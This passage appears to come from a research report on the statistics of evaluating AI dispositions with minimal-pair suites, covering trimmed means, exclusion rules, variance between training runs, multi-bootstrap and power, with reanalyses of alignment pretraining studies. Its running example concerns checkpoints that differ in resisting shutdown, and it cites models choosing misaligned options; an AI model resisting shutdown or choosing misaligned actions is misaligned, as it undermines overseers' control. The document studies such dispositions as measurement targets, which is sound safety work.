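The median can also be less precise than the mean. If the differences follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57 percent more pairs than the mean for the same standard error, while the 10 percent trimmed mean needs only about 6 percent more. When there are many extreme values, either can be more precise than the mean. The trimmed mean needs its own formula for the standard error, because applying the ordinary formula to the remaining pairs underestimates it. Another option is to convert margins to probabilities,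 so that no pair can change by more than 1.

Trimming extreme values does not guarantee a robust result. Broderick and colleagues re-examined a study of cash payments to poor households in Mexico. The study's analysts had removed the highest spending values among better-off neighbours but had not trimmed the data for the poor households. The results for the neighbours were still much more fragile than those for the poor households.

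When pairs come from templates, the tester can recompute the gap with each template left out in turn. Suppose the 200 pairs in the running example came from 20 templates, with ten pairs each. If one template supplied 8 of B's net lead of 12 pairs, removing it would reduce the gap from 6 points to 2.1. If no template supplied more than 2, removing any one of them would leave a gap of at least 5.3 points. This check needs no new scoring, but it can miss a flaw that two templates share, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

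### Exclusion rules fixed in advance

Testers should remove faulty pairs, but they should choose which ones before anyone sees the scores. In the running example, dropping two pairs made B's lead significant, and someone who wants that result can find two pairs with something wrong among 200. With 52 discordant pairs, a tester who could drop two of them after seeing the scores would report a significant difference between equally aligned checkpoints about one time in eight, instead of the intended one in twenty.

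A rule for excluding pairs should be specific enough that two people applying it get the same result. For example, it could exclude a pair if the texts differ in length by more than two tokens, if they differ in more than the trait, or if either of two reviewers can't tell which text is aligned. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar published their grounds for removal, and their annotator did not know which suite a sentence came from. Two other annotators then checked a sample and largely agreed. Reviewers of a disposition suite should also not know either checkpoint's margins.

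Exclusion rules add review work and reduce the number of pairs. If a rule excludes a tenth of the pairs, the tester has to write about 11 percent more to keep the same statistical power. Rules as strict as the list used by Blodgett and colleagues would have left almost nothing of StereoSet, so it is better to apply such rules while writing the suite than afterwards. If the tester finds a fault only after scoring, they can report the result with and without the pair and leave the pair out of the next version, as Simonsohn suggests for doubtful items.

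### A narrow change or an artefact?

Sometimes a real difference between the models appears only in the extreme pairs. If B has learned to resist shutdown only during an overnight backup, and five of the 200 pairs describe one, only those five will shift. A trimmed mean would discard the only evidence of the change.

The tester can begin by comparing the two checkpoints token by token. Because a margin is a sum over tokens, this shows which words produced the 12-nat shift. If nearly all of the shift comes from a product name or a misspelling, the pair is probably weak evidence about shutdown. A real change is more plausible if the shift comes from the words that describe accepting or resisting shutdown.

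The next step is to test the model on two new sets of texts. One set describes the same situation in different words. The other consists of control pairs that keep the suspect words but have nothing to do with shutdown. Pikuliak and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, built control groups for the bias suites StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs and obtained illogical results.

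| Same situation, new words | Same words, no shutdown | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | No shift | A real change, limited to this situation |
| No shift | Shift | An effect of the wording |
| Shift | Shift | A broader change in the model's language, so the new pairs need better matching |
| No shift | No shift | Something peculiar to the original texts, such as a memorised passage |

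This check needs few new pairs because the suspected effect is large. If the shift during backups averages 6 nats and varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 6, about ten new pairs are enough to detect it with 80 percent power. The original five pairs probably give too high an estimate of the shift, as with Kaplan's preliminary run, so the estimate should come from the new pairs alone.

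## Do training runs and checkpoints vary more than pairs do?

Testing on new texts can confirm that checkpoint B differs from checkpoint A, but it can't show what caused the difference. Suppose A was trained on ordinary text, and B, in a separate run, on ordinary text plus stories about cooperative AI systems. A developer deciding whether to add such stories to the next model's training data needs to evaluate the training method, so the variation between training runs matters too.

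Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish an artifact (one trained model) from the procedure that produced it. If a claim is about the procedure, scoring a thousand pairs on one training run still measures only one case. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* goes further and treats variation between training runs as the error bar that matters for comparing training recipes.

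### A limit that more pairs cannot lower

If a tester trains *R* models with each method and scores them all on the same *n* pairs, the variance of the average difference between the methods is about

item variance / *n* + 2 × run variance / *R*

Here the run variance is the variance between runs in the score a model would get on unlimited pairs. It is multiplied by 2 because the runs of both methods vary. Adding pairs shrinks only the first term.

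Suppose the run standard deviation is 1.5 points and the developer trains one model with each method. Even with unlimited pairs, the standard error is √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points, so the minimum detectable effect is at least about 5.9 points. The table gives the minimum detectable effect in points, using the item variance of the running example.

| Pairs | 1 run per method | 3 runs per method | 10 runs per method |
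|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 5,000 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

With 200 pairs, most of the error comes from the pairs, and extra runs hardly help. With one run per method, the runs become the larger source of error at about 570 pairs. To detect a 6-point difference between the methods, the developer would need nearly 30,000 pairs with one run per method, but only about 830 with three.

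The table assumes the developer already knows the run variance. A developer who has to estimate it from three runs per method needs a critical value of up to 2.78 instead of 1.96, and one run per method gives no estimate.

### How much repeated runs differ

The closest evidence for minimal pairs comes from BLiMP, a suite of 67,000 grammatical pairs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a model benefits from early training on an artificial language of matched brackets. Across three seeds, the gain on general ability tests was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. The three models trained without the early phase differed from one another by up to 1.6 points on BLiMP, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points between runs. If BLiMP's pairs were independent, the choice of pairs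 would add less than 0.2 points of error, far less than the variation between runs. But the pairs come from only 67 templates, and part of that variation may reflect a few grammatical contrasts that some runs learned better than others.

An earlier and larger measurement comes from Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in the seed for their initial weights, and found that the standard deviation between runs was generally well below the 95 percent confidence interval for a single model. Dividing the interval by 1.96, to turn it into a standard error, gives a fairer comparison:

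| Test | Questions | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On this basis, the runs varied more than the questions on 5 of the 14 tests. Comparing models on the same questions reduces the error from the questions but not the error from the runs, so run variance matters more in a comparison than the table suggests.

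The test's format also affected the variation between runs. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 0.57 points when the models had to choose a letter and did no better than chance. It was 0.22 points when the test compared the probabilities of the answer texts, as minimal-pair tests do.

Other studies differ widely on how much training runs vary. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations between seeds of 0.03 to 0.56 points for models of 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters trained on randomly selected text. Each estimate comes from only three runs, so the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), some training setups produced a gain in one run and a loss in another, although the runs differed only by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that the variation from training in its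 fine-tuned models is roughly twice the usual sampling error.

Giving both methods the same seed probably doesn't help much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the loss, a model's average prediction error on text, varied across five runs. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Either change alone therefore produced nearly as much variation as both together. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) likewise found large differences in test scores between 1.3-billion-parameter models that had seen the same data in the same order. Two methods that use different data will also differ in data order, even if they start from identical weights.

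### Lucky runs and lucky pairs

Some of the variation between runs would disappear on a larger suite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports on 60,000 training runs of a small image classifier. Accuracy on 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs, but the runs that did best on one half of the images did almost no better than average on the other half. Each image had its own probability of being misclassified, and a run's error on one image was nearly independent of its errors on the others. Jordan estimates that with an unlimited supply of images the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points.

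The estimate removes what the coin tosses contribute:

true run variance ≈ variance of the runs' scores − average variance of one item across runs / *n*

Suppose a tester scores ten runs of one method on 200 pairs, and the runs' preference rates have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, or a variance of 0.00073. On an average pair, the yes-or-no result has a variance of 0.10 across the runs. Independent changes on single pairs therefore account for 0.10/200, or 0.0005, of the total variance. The remaining 0.00023 corresponds to a run standard deviation of 1.5 points. A tester who put 2.7 into the formula for comparing methods would count the independent changes twice, because the item variance already includes them.

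Some of the figures from Madaan and colleagues fit this pattern. HellaSwag has 100 times as many questions as COPA, and its standard deviation between runs is about a tenth as large, which is what independent coin tosses would produce. The tests differ in other ways, so this could be a coincidence.

Runs with similar averages can disagree on many items. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, but on two science tests the answers of different runs agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If two models each favour the aligned text on 60 percent of pairs, a kappa of 0.5 means they disagree on 24 percent of pairs. In the running example, A and B disagree on 26 percent, so two runs of a single method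 might produce nearly as many discordant pairs.

Jordan found two exceptions, and both could apply to dispositions. One is unstable training. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs per model, the estimated true standard deviation on a test of paraphrases was 0.21 points for the language model BERT-Base and 2.08 for the larger BERT-Large. The other is a test that differs from the training data. Classifiers trained on photographs had a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on new photographs but 0.257 on sketches. Scenes in which an AI system decides whether to accept a shutdown are probably rare in pretraining text, so a disposition suite may be more like the sketches than the new photographs.

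Scores on bias tests vary a great deal between runs. Sellam and colleagues trained BERT 25 times and measured how closely its reading of pronouns followed the real share of men and women in 60 occupations. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the runs, while accuracy on the same sentences stayed near 63 percent. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw large differences between seeds on their bias measures, including the gender part of CrowS-Pairs. They suspect that the tests are too small or too poor to be reliable and that the models' biases did not really differ so much. Jordan's estimate could help to distinguish unreliable tests from real differences in bias, at least where errors in the items affect each run independently.

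Wang also suggests comparing runs of the same method with an ordinary paired test. If the runs differ only by independent changes on single items, about 5 percent of the comparisons will be significant at the 5 percent level. The share was higher on Natural Questions, so the runs there differed in their overall level, and it was lower on HellaSwag. Wang concludes that variation between seeds is an intuitive standard for judging a difference but not the statistical one. This conclusion is right for a comparison of two particular models, but not for a claim about a method.

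### Checkpoints as a cheap measure of noise

Few developers can afford to repeat a large pretraining run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether the variation in scores between successive checkpoints could substitute for the variation between runs. Over the last 30 checkpoints of training, the scores of one-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a science test, spanned a range of 1.7 points. If the checkpoints fluctuate independently, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

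They also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores fluctuated between the late checkpoints of one run also varied between runs. Across tests, checkpoint noise accounted for 82 percent of the variation in seed noise and 86 percent of the variation in data-order noise. A tester with a single run can therefore find out from its checkpoints which suites are noisy. But the two kinds of noise may differ in size, so checkpoint variance cannot simply replace run variance in the formula.

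Heineman and colleagues define a test's signal as the largest difference in score between any two models, and its noise as the standard deviation of scores over the final checkpoints, both divided by the average score. They then compared models trained on 25 different text collections. They counted a test's decision between two collections as correct if it ranked them in the same order with small models as with one-billion-parameter models. The ratio of signal to noise explained 63 percent of the variation between tests in how often their decisions were correct, while neither signal nor noise alone was predictive.

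They tried three ways to improve the ratio:

- **Averaging checkpoints.** Using the average score of the last few checkpoints raised the share of correct decisions from 68.9 to 71.3 percent when they judged models by their average over 30 tests. On single tests the gains were mostly smaller, and a few results got slightly worse.
- **Continuous scores.** Scoring the log-probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length, led to better decisions on 90 percent of tests. On ARC Challenge the share of correct decisions rose from 83 to 95 percent.
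- **Selecting subsets.** Sixteen of MMLU's subjects gave 2.6 percentage points more correct decisions than the whole test. Six topics from AutoBencher, a test written by a language model, gave 5 points more than all of them.

The second result does not apply directly to margins. The probability of a correct answer rises as a model gets better at predicting text in general, which helps in ranking abilities. The probability of an aligned text would rise for the same reason, so a disposition suite has to subtract the probability of the opposite text and may lose some of the gain.

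Madaan and colleagues also report much higher ratios of average score to standard deviation for continuous scores than for accuracy, such as 382 instead of 46 on ARC Challenge. But both averages include the 25 percent that a model would score by guessing. Subtracting this guessing level reduces the ratios to 26 for the continuous score and 17 for accuracy. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, the same correction leaves accuracy with a slightly higher ratio. Their results on the course of training are better evidence for continuous scores. On COPA, which has 100 two-choice questions, the rank correlation between the score and the amount of training was 0.56 for accuracy and 0.90 for the continuous score.

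In Heineman and colleagues' experiments, adding questions improved every test up to about 1,000 questions, but some improved little after that. AutoBencher, with 33,000 questions, had more checkpoint noise than any other test in the comparison, and 300 questions from ARC Easy had less noise than the full AutoBencher set. This is evidence against making a suite large by generating thousands of mediocre pairs, but we can infer less from it about a large suite of good pairs.

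### What a training curve hides

Developers often plot a score against training steps and trust a difference if the curves for two runs stay apart. Wang points out that every checkpoint on such a curve answers the same questions, so the curve cannot show the error from the choice of questions. Suppose B's run leads A's by about 6 points on the running example's 200 pairs at each of the last 20 checkpoints. The standard error from the choice of pairs is still about 3.6 points, because a different set of 200 pairs could have lowered B's whole curve.

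Averaging over checkpoints can still make a comparison more sensitive. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. With one checkpoint from each run, the gap was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5, close to the most that averaging five results can achieve, which is an increase by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The gain was this large because the models sampled their answers, and sampling contributed about six times as much error as the choice of tasks.

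Averaging checkpoints should help less with likelihood scoring, because it doesn't use sampled answers. If independent fluctuation between neighbouring checkpoints accounts for a quarter of the variance in the paired difference, averaging five checkpoints would raise the ratio only from 1.7 to 1.9. The average would also measure the last stretch of training instead of the final model, so a disposition that changed quickly during that stretch would look weaker than it is.

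### Resampling runs and pairs together

Sellam and colleagues extended the bootstrap to cover both sources of error. Their multi-bootstrap works like this for two training methods:

1. Score every run of both methods on the same pairs.
2. Draw pairs at random with replacement, and use the same draw for all the runs.
3. Draw runs at random with replacement. If each run of the second method continues from a run of the first, draw the two together. If the runs are separate, draw them separately for each method.
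4. Average the scores over the runs and pairs drawn, and subtract one method's average from the other's.
5. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and read off the confidence interval as in the ordinary bootstrap.

They used it to test a treatment for gender bias that trains the model on text with swapped pronouns. Training each of the 25 models further on such text lowered the average correlation with real occupations from 0.42 to 0.26 (*p* = 0.001). They then compared these models with 25 others trained on swapped text from the beginning, which had an average of 0.19. The *p*-value for this further reduction was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. An analyst who resampled only the runs would have reported a clear improvement that the full analysis does not support.

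By a rough calculation from these *p*-values, the 60 occupations contributed more error than the runs did, but only because there were 25 runs of each method. With one run of each, the runs would have contributed about three times as much error as the occupations.

The multi-bootstrap needs more than a few runs. It can't estimate run variance from one run of each method, and on average it understates that variance by a third with three runs and by a fifth with five. Each score in BLiMP-RO is based on five runs.

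### When one run is enough

One run of each method is enough when the developer is choosing between two finished models, such as two candidates for release. The developer can then spend the whole budget on pairs.

One training run per method is usually not enough to attribute a difference to a change in the training data. Even with unlimited pairs, the 6-point gap between A and B would be unremarkable between two runs of the same method if the standard deviation between runs were above 2.2 points. A much larger gap can support such a claim without repeated runs. A 30-point gap would be unremarkable only if that standard deviation were nearly 11 points, far more than any figure given above for pretraining runs.

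Researchers have less reason to use only one run when they study fine-tuning, because repeating it takes little compute. Starting each pair of runs from the same pretrained model removes that model's own score from the comparison. The conclusion then applies only to fine-tuning that model, so a developer who wants to generalise to other pretrained models needs several of those as well.

### What would settle it for dispositions

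To estimate the true run variance and see whether it falls as models grow, someone would have to score one disposition suite on many pretraining runs that differ only by chance, then apply Jordan's formula. Suitable models are already public. Van der Wal and colleagues released ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Heineman and colleagues released their 20 larger models. Scoring by likelihood would take little compute.

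Ten runs would give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. If the true scores of those ten had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation across all such runs would be about 1.0 to 2.7 points. The tester would also need to decide in advance how to handle failed runs, because two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in loss during training and unusual accuracy at the end.

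The smallest models may not distinguish accepting a shutdown from resisting one, in which case their scores would be poor measures of their dispositions. A better experiment would be to train several one-billion-parameter models with a change to the data and several without it. Heineman and colleagues used about 23,000 GPU-hours for 20 runs, slightly more than the 20,000 that Tice and colleagues used for each of their larger runs.

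If the run standard deviation for dispositions were 0.3 points, a developer could detect differences as small as 1.2 points with one run of each method and enough pairs. If the standard deviation were 3 points, a developer with 1,000 pairs would gain more from a second run of each method than from any number of additional pairs.

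## How often have comparisons been too small for the effects they sought?

Whether a suite is too small depends on the size of the difference it is meant to detect. To judge past comparisons, a reader therefore needs to know how large the differences were and the smallest difference the test could detect. Most of the evidence comes from tests of ability. Studies of dispositions in base models are few and recent, and one of them has thousands of questions but only one training run per condition.

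### Claimed gains on language tests before 2020

Card and colleagues carried out the first such survey in 2020. They took 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers on GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, and compared the average gain on each task with the minimum detectable effect. This minimum depends on how often two systems agree, which they estimated from the answers of ten strong models.

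| Test | Items | Best accuracy in May 2020 | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 147 | 94.5% | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE (inference) | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| MNLI (inference) | 9,796 | 91.6% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

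On the first three tests, the average claimed gain was smaller than the test could reliably detect. This comparison makes the tests look more adequate than they were, because many of the gains were over older, weaker systems. A new system would have had to beat the best system of 2020, and its gain would probably have been smaller.

High scores made the problem worse. The best system on WNLI had only 5.5 points left to gain, so a new system would have needed to remove nearly every remaining error to produce a detectable difference. Card and colleagues suggested expanding or retiring MRPC and SST-2.

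Most of the surveyed papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues estimated how many results would have been significant. They predicted the gain in each comparison from the other comparisons, because power calculated from a comparison's own observed gap only restates its *p*-value. By this estimate, 46 percent of the comparisons had adequate power and about 51 percent would have been significant, but only 37 percent met both conditions. More than a quarter of the significant results would therefore have come from tests with inadequate power. These figures are rough because the predictions explained only about two thirds of the variation in gains.

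Tests with human raters were smaller still. Of 117 comparisons in 41 papers from a 2019 conference on language technology, 69 percent used 100 items or fewer, and 18 percent used more than 200. The most common number of ratings per item was three. In simulations with typical variation between raters and items, 100 items with three ratings each had adequate power only if the systems differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale. Minimal pairs need no raters, but people who build suites of them face the same temptation to choose a round number, such as 100, without checking how small a difference it can detect.

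Typical machine translation tests came close to the conventional 80 percent power. With 2,000 sentences, such a test had about 75 percent power to detect a gain of one point in BLEU, the usual translation score.

### What a weak test does to a significant result

A significant result from a weak test exaggerates the difference and may even have the wrong sign. Suppose the true gap between checkpoints A and B is 1 point, and a tester measures it with 200 pairs like those in the running example. The estimated gap has to reach 7 points to be significant. Most of that has to come from chance, which can push the estimate below zero almost as easily as above it.

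The table shows what happens for several true gaps, if 26 percent of the pairs are discordant.

| True gap | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Significant gaps with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 8.5 points | 21% |
| 2 points | 9% | 8.7 points | 7% |
| 3 points | 13% | 8.8 points | 2% |
| 6 points | 39% | 9.5 points | under 0.1% |
| 10 points | 81% | 11.2 points | under 0.1% |

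For true gaps of up to 6 points, the average size of significant results is nearly the same whatever the true gap is. A significant gap of 9 points on this suite is therefore fairly good evidence of the true gap's direction but very weak evidence of its size, because the observed gap mostly reflects the suite's significance threshold.

The first row is close to a simulation by Gelman and Carlin (2014). *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) reports that significant results from a study with 6 percent power exaggerated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24 percent of them had the wrong sign.

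The same guide describes how the error spreads to later studies. A researcher uses the inflated effect to plan a confirmatory trial, which is then far too small, and its failure seems to contradict the first result. With minimal pairs, a researcher who believed the gap was 8.5 points would plan a second suite of about 275 pairs, but detecting the true gap of 1 point would take about 20,400. The second suite would almost certainly show no significant difference, even though the models differ.

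These errors come from selecting significant results. If testers published every comparison, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel on average. Selection can also happen before publication, as in Kaplan's preliminary run.

A common sign of selective publication is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. Card and colleagues looked for this pattern among the tests with human raters and found a slight tendency in that direction, well within what chance would produce (*p* = 0.32). Their survey shows that many tests were weak, but not how much selection inflated the published gains.

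### Leaderboards in 2026

Kotawala asked how many of the gaps on public leaderboards come from tests large enough to detect them. The first data set has 40 comparisons among five open models on four ability tests. For each one, Kotawala calculated how many questions it would take to detect a gap of the observed size with 80 percent power, and called the comparison unresolved if the test had fewer. Eleven of the 40 were unresolved. These were all seven comparisons with gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 comparisons with larger gaps had enough questions.

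A comparison counts as resolved only if the observed gap exceeds 2.8 standard errors. Statistical significance requires only 1.96, so an unresolved comparison can still be significant. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points. The *p*-value was 0.049 on the ordinary McNemar test and 0.054 on the exact version. The comparison was unresolved either way, because HellaSwag had only about half the questions needed.

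The standard also misclassifies some adequate tests. If the true gap equals the minimum detectable effect, the test has 80 percent power by definition, but the observed gap will fall below 2.8 standard errors about half the time. Kotawala's count of 11 comparisons therefore does not estimate how many tests lacked power, and is more useful as a warning about particular gaps. Card and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting each gain from other papers, so the two surveys' percentages are not comparable.

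The second data set covers the top ten models on the leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, an exam of 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring ranks were unresolved, all of them smaller than 0.9 points. One of these, a gap of 0.86 points, was still significant, with a *z* of about 2.7. A slightly larger gap, 0.91 points, was resolved because those two models tended to get the same questions right.

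When Kotawala treated the exam's 14 subjects as clusters, the number of unresolved gaps rose from four to six. The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 points, which 432 independent questions would be enough to detect. But most of that lead came from certain subjects, so detecting it with clustering taken into account would take 13,621 questions. The gap was still about 2.6 standard errors from zero after the correction. The fifth model's lead over the sixth was 1.9 points, which was highly significant if the questions were independent but only about 1.6 standard errors from zero after the correction.

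MMLU-Pro always contains the same subjects, so only a claim about exams in general needs this correction. The number of unresolved gaps also depends on how the questions are clustered. Splitting each subject in half left five of the nine gaps unresolved, while grouping the questions into four bands of difficulty left all nine unresolved. Grouping by difficulty is hard to justify, because nobody wants to generalise from these bands to others.

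The number of comparisons also matters. A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons increased the number of unresolved comparisons in the first data set from 11 to 14.

Models in neighbouring ranks are the hardest to tell apart on any leaderboard, because ranking puts the most similar scores side by side. Successive checkpoints in a training run are likely to differ by equally small amounts, and they are usually compared on far fewer than 12,032 items.

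### Large and small effects in alignment pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, is the closest available case for base-model dispositions. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on higher-quality text in a shorter stage called midtraining. For some models, about 1 percent of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly. The study's 4,174 two-choice scenarios are not strict minimal pairs, because the two options may differ in many words.

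Another language model wrote the scenarios from published texts on AI safety. The synthetic documents portrayed AI systems in situations like those in the 2,671 article questions. On average, each of these questions had nearly 2,800 matching documents of each kind. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents, so results on them show whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

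The positive documents reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent on the article questions and from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions. The only change with the negative documents was the 6-point rise on the article questions. A third model, trained on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI, made misaligned choices 31 percent of the time on the article questions and 22 percent of the time on the textbook questions.

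The published error bars cover only variation across the eight prompt formats (four wordings, each with two orders of the options). The calculations below are a new analysis, based only on the rates and numbers of questions that Tice and colleagues published.

The 36-point drop is easy to detect. By the formula, two separate sets of questions would need about 20 independent items each, although the bell curve is only a rough guide with so few. Detecting the 6-point rise would take about 1,080 items per set. With 2,671 independent questions, the standard error of the rise is 1.4 points, so *z* is about 4.4.

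But the questions are not independent. The article questions came from 136 texts: 53 posts from an Anthropic blog, 33 from a Redwood Research blog, 25 essays by Joe Carlsmith, 24 podcast transcripts and the scenario *AI 2027*. That is about 20 questions per text. The textbook questions came from ten chapters of one book, about 150 per chapter. Questions from the same source may share a theme or a way of framing the choice.

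The 6-point rise is no longer significant if the design effect exceeds about 5. With 20 questions per text, that happens when the correlation within texts exceeds 0.22. The table gives the corresponding limit for other results. The calculations treat the models' scores as unpaired, assume equal numbers of questions per source, and use a stricter threshold for the textbook questions because there are only ten chapters.

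| Documents added | Questions | Misaligned choices | *z* if questions are independent | Correlation within sources that removes significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, throughout training | Articles | 45% to 9% | 32 | None |
| Positive, throughout training | Textbook | 40% to 6% | 24 | 0.76 |
| Negative, throughout training | Articles | 45% to 51% | 4.4 | 0.22 |
| Negative, midtraining only | Articles | 45% to 67% | 17 | None |
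| Negative, midtraining only | Textbook | 40% to 60% | 11 | 0.16 |

"None" means the result would remain significant even if the questions from each text counted as a single observation. For the 36-point drop, *z* would still be about 7.

The unpaired calculation is conservative, because both models answered the same questions. If 26 percent of the questions were discordant, as in the running example, the 6-point rise would have a *z* of 6.1 and would remain significant up to a correlation of about 0.47 between paired differences. The highest such correlation Kotawala found within MMLU-Pro's subjects was 0.036, which would barely affect this result. Questions from one blog post probably have more in common than questions in one exam subject, but the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the 6-point rise. Anyone with the scores for each question could check this by resampling whole texts.

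Clustering is a bigger problem for the finding that negative documents had no effect on the textbook questions. If the questions were independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference would extend about 3.5 points to either side of zero and exclude a 6-point rise. But each chapter supplied so many questions that even a correlation of 0.02 within chapters would double the standard error. With only ten chapters, the interval would then extend about 8 points either way. The contrast between the article and textbook results would also no longer be statistically significant, though it looks very unlikely to be chance if the questions are independent.

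### One training run per condition

The more serious reason to doubt the 6-point rise is that Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. As with the gap between A and B, a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs would make the rise unremarkable. For the 36-point drop, the standard deviation would have to be about 13 points. They cite evidence that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, but part of that evidence comes from van der Wal and colleagues, who found that scores were stable on ability tests but differed widely on measures of bias.

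Later results from the same models add to the doubt. All the models went through identical training as assistants. Afterwards, without a system prompt (a standing instruction to the assistant), the model with negative documents chose the misaligned option on 27 percent of the article questions, compared with 35 percent for the baseline. Before this training, it had been 6 points above the baseline. On the textbook questions, it was now 10 points below. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to remove. They could be right, but a difference between two particular runs could also produce such a reversal.

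Earlier, during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the model's misalignment rate had fallen substantially, although the share of negative documents in the text had not changed. The researchers could not explain the fall.

The models given negative documents only in midtraining provide stronger evidence that such documents have an effect. They started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the baseline, which removes the variation from separate pretraining runs. Misaligned choices rose by 22 points on the article questions and by 20 on the textbook questions. When the documents came in a short extra stage after midtraining, the rises were 29 and 28 points. The lack of an effect on the textbook questions therefore applies to documents spread throughout training, not to negative documents in general.

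Adding more questions would not settle what caused the 6-point rise. Each full training run cost an estimated 35,000 dollars, so one more run each of the baseline and the negative condition would cost about 70,000. Those two runs would show whether the rise occurs again, but would give only a crude estimate of the variation between runs.

### Effects in other studies of dispositions

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) also changed what base models read before they became assistants. Their models act as dispatchers who choose one of five ships for a trading run. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The team then fine-tuned all the models on examples of the task before measuring their choices, so the results do not describe base models directly.

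Some of the effects were very large. When the examples fitted both motives equally well, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90 percent of the time after reading the charter documents. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13 percent. A few dozen independent test cases would be more than enough to detect such a change.

Other effects were much smaller. The charter has seven rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. In another experiment, the team replaced the examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices, and used a model that did not write out its reasoning. The charter documents then made a difference of only 8 points.

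The next table gives the number of independent items needed to detect several of these changes with 80 percent power, again with an unpaired test.

| Study | Change | Rates | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Positive documents | 45% to 9% misaligned | 20 |
| Baines and colleagues | Charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air | 19% to 53% compliant | 27 |
| Tice and colleagues | Text about AI removed | 45% to 31% misaligned | 185 |
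| Baines and colleagues | Charter documents, Gemma 3 27B | 26% to 37% compliant | 276 |
| Tice and colleagues | Negative documents | 45% to 51% misaligned | 1,080 |

However many trading runs a tester generated, a claim about undemonstrated rules in general would still depend on a sample of two.

All these changes followed deliberate and often heavy training on the trait itself. Ordinary training does not target a trait this way, so neighbouring checkpoints probably differ by less. The largest effects are therefore a poor guide to how many pairs a suite needs to detect gradual drift.

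Studies also differ in what their error bars cover:

| Study | Models | Items | Effect | Error bars cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Base models | 4,174 two-option questions | 0 to 36 points from added documents | Prompt formats |
| Brazilek and Dunn | Base models | 50 prompts with two endings | 0.18 in average margin between two models | Training seeds, in the fine-tuning comparisons |
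| Kaplan | Chat models | 30 questions in six wordings | 5 to 43 points, self-interest with reasoning off | Questions |

A reader therefore cannot compare the precision of these three studies by comparing the widths of their intervals.

If a test has 50 independent questions, about as many as the larger tests of emergent misalignment use, and a discordant share of 26 percent, its minimum detectable effect is about 19 points. Such a test could reliably detect the 36-point drop but not the 14-point effect of removing text about AI.

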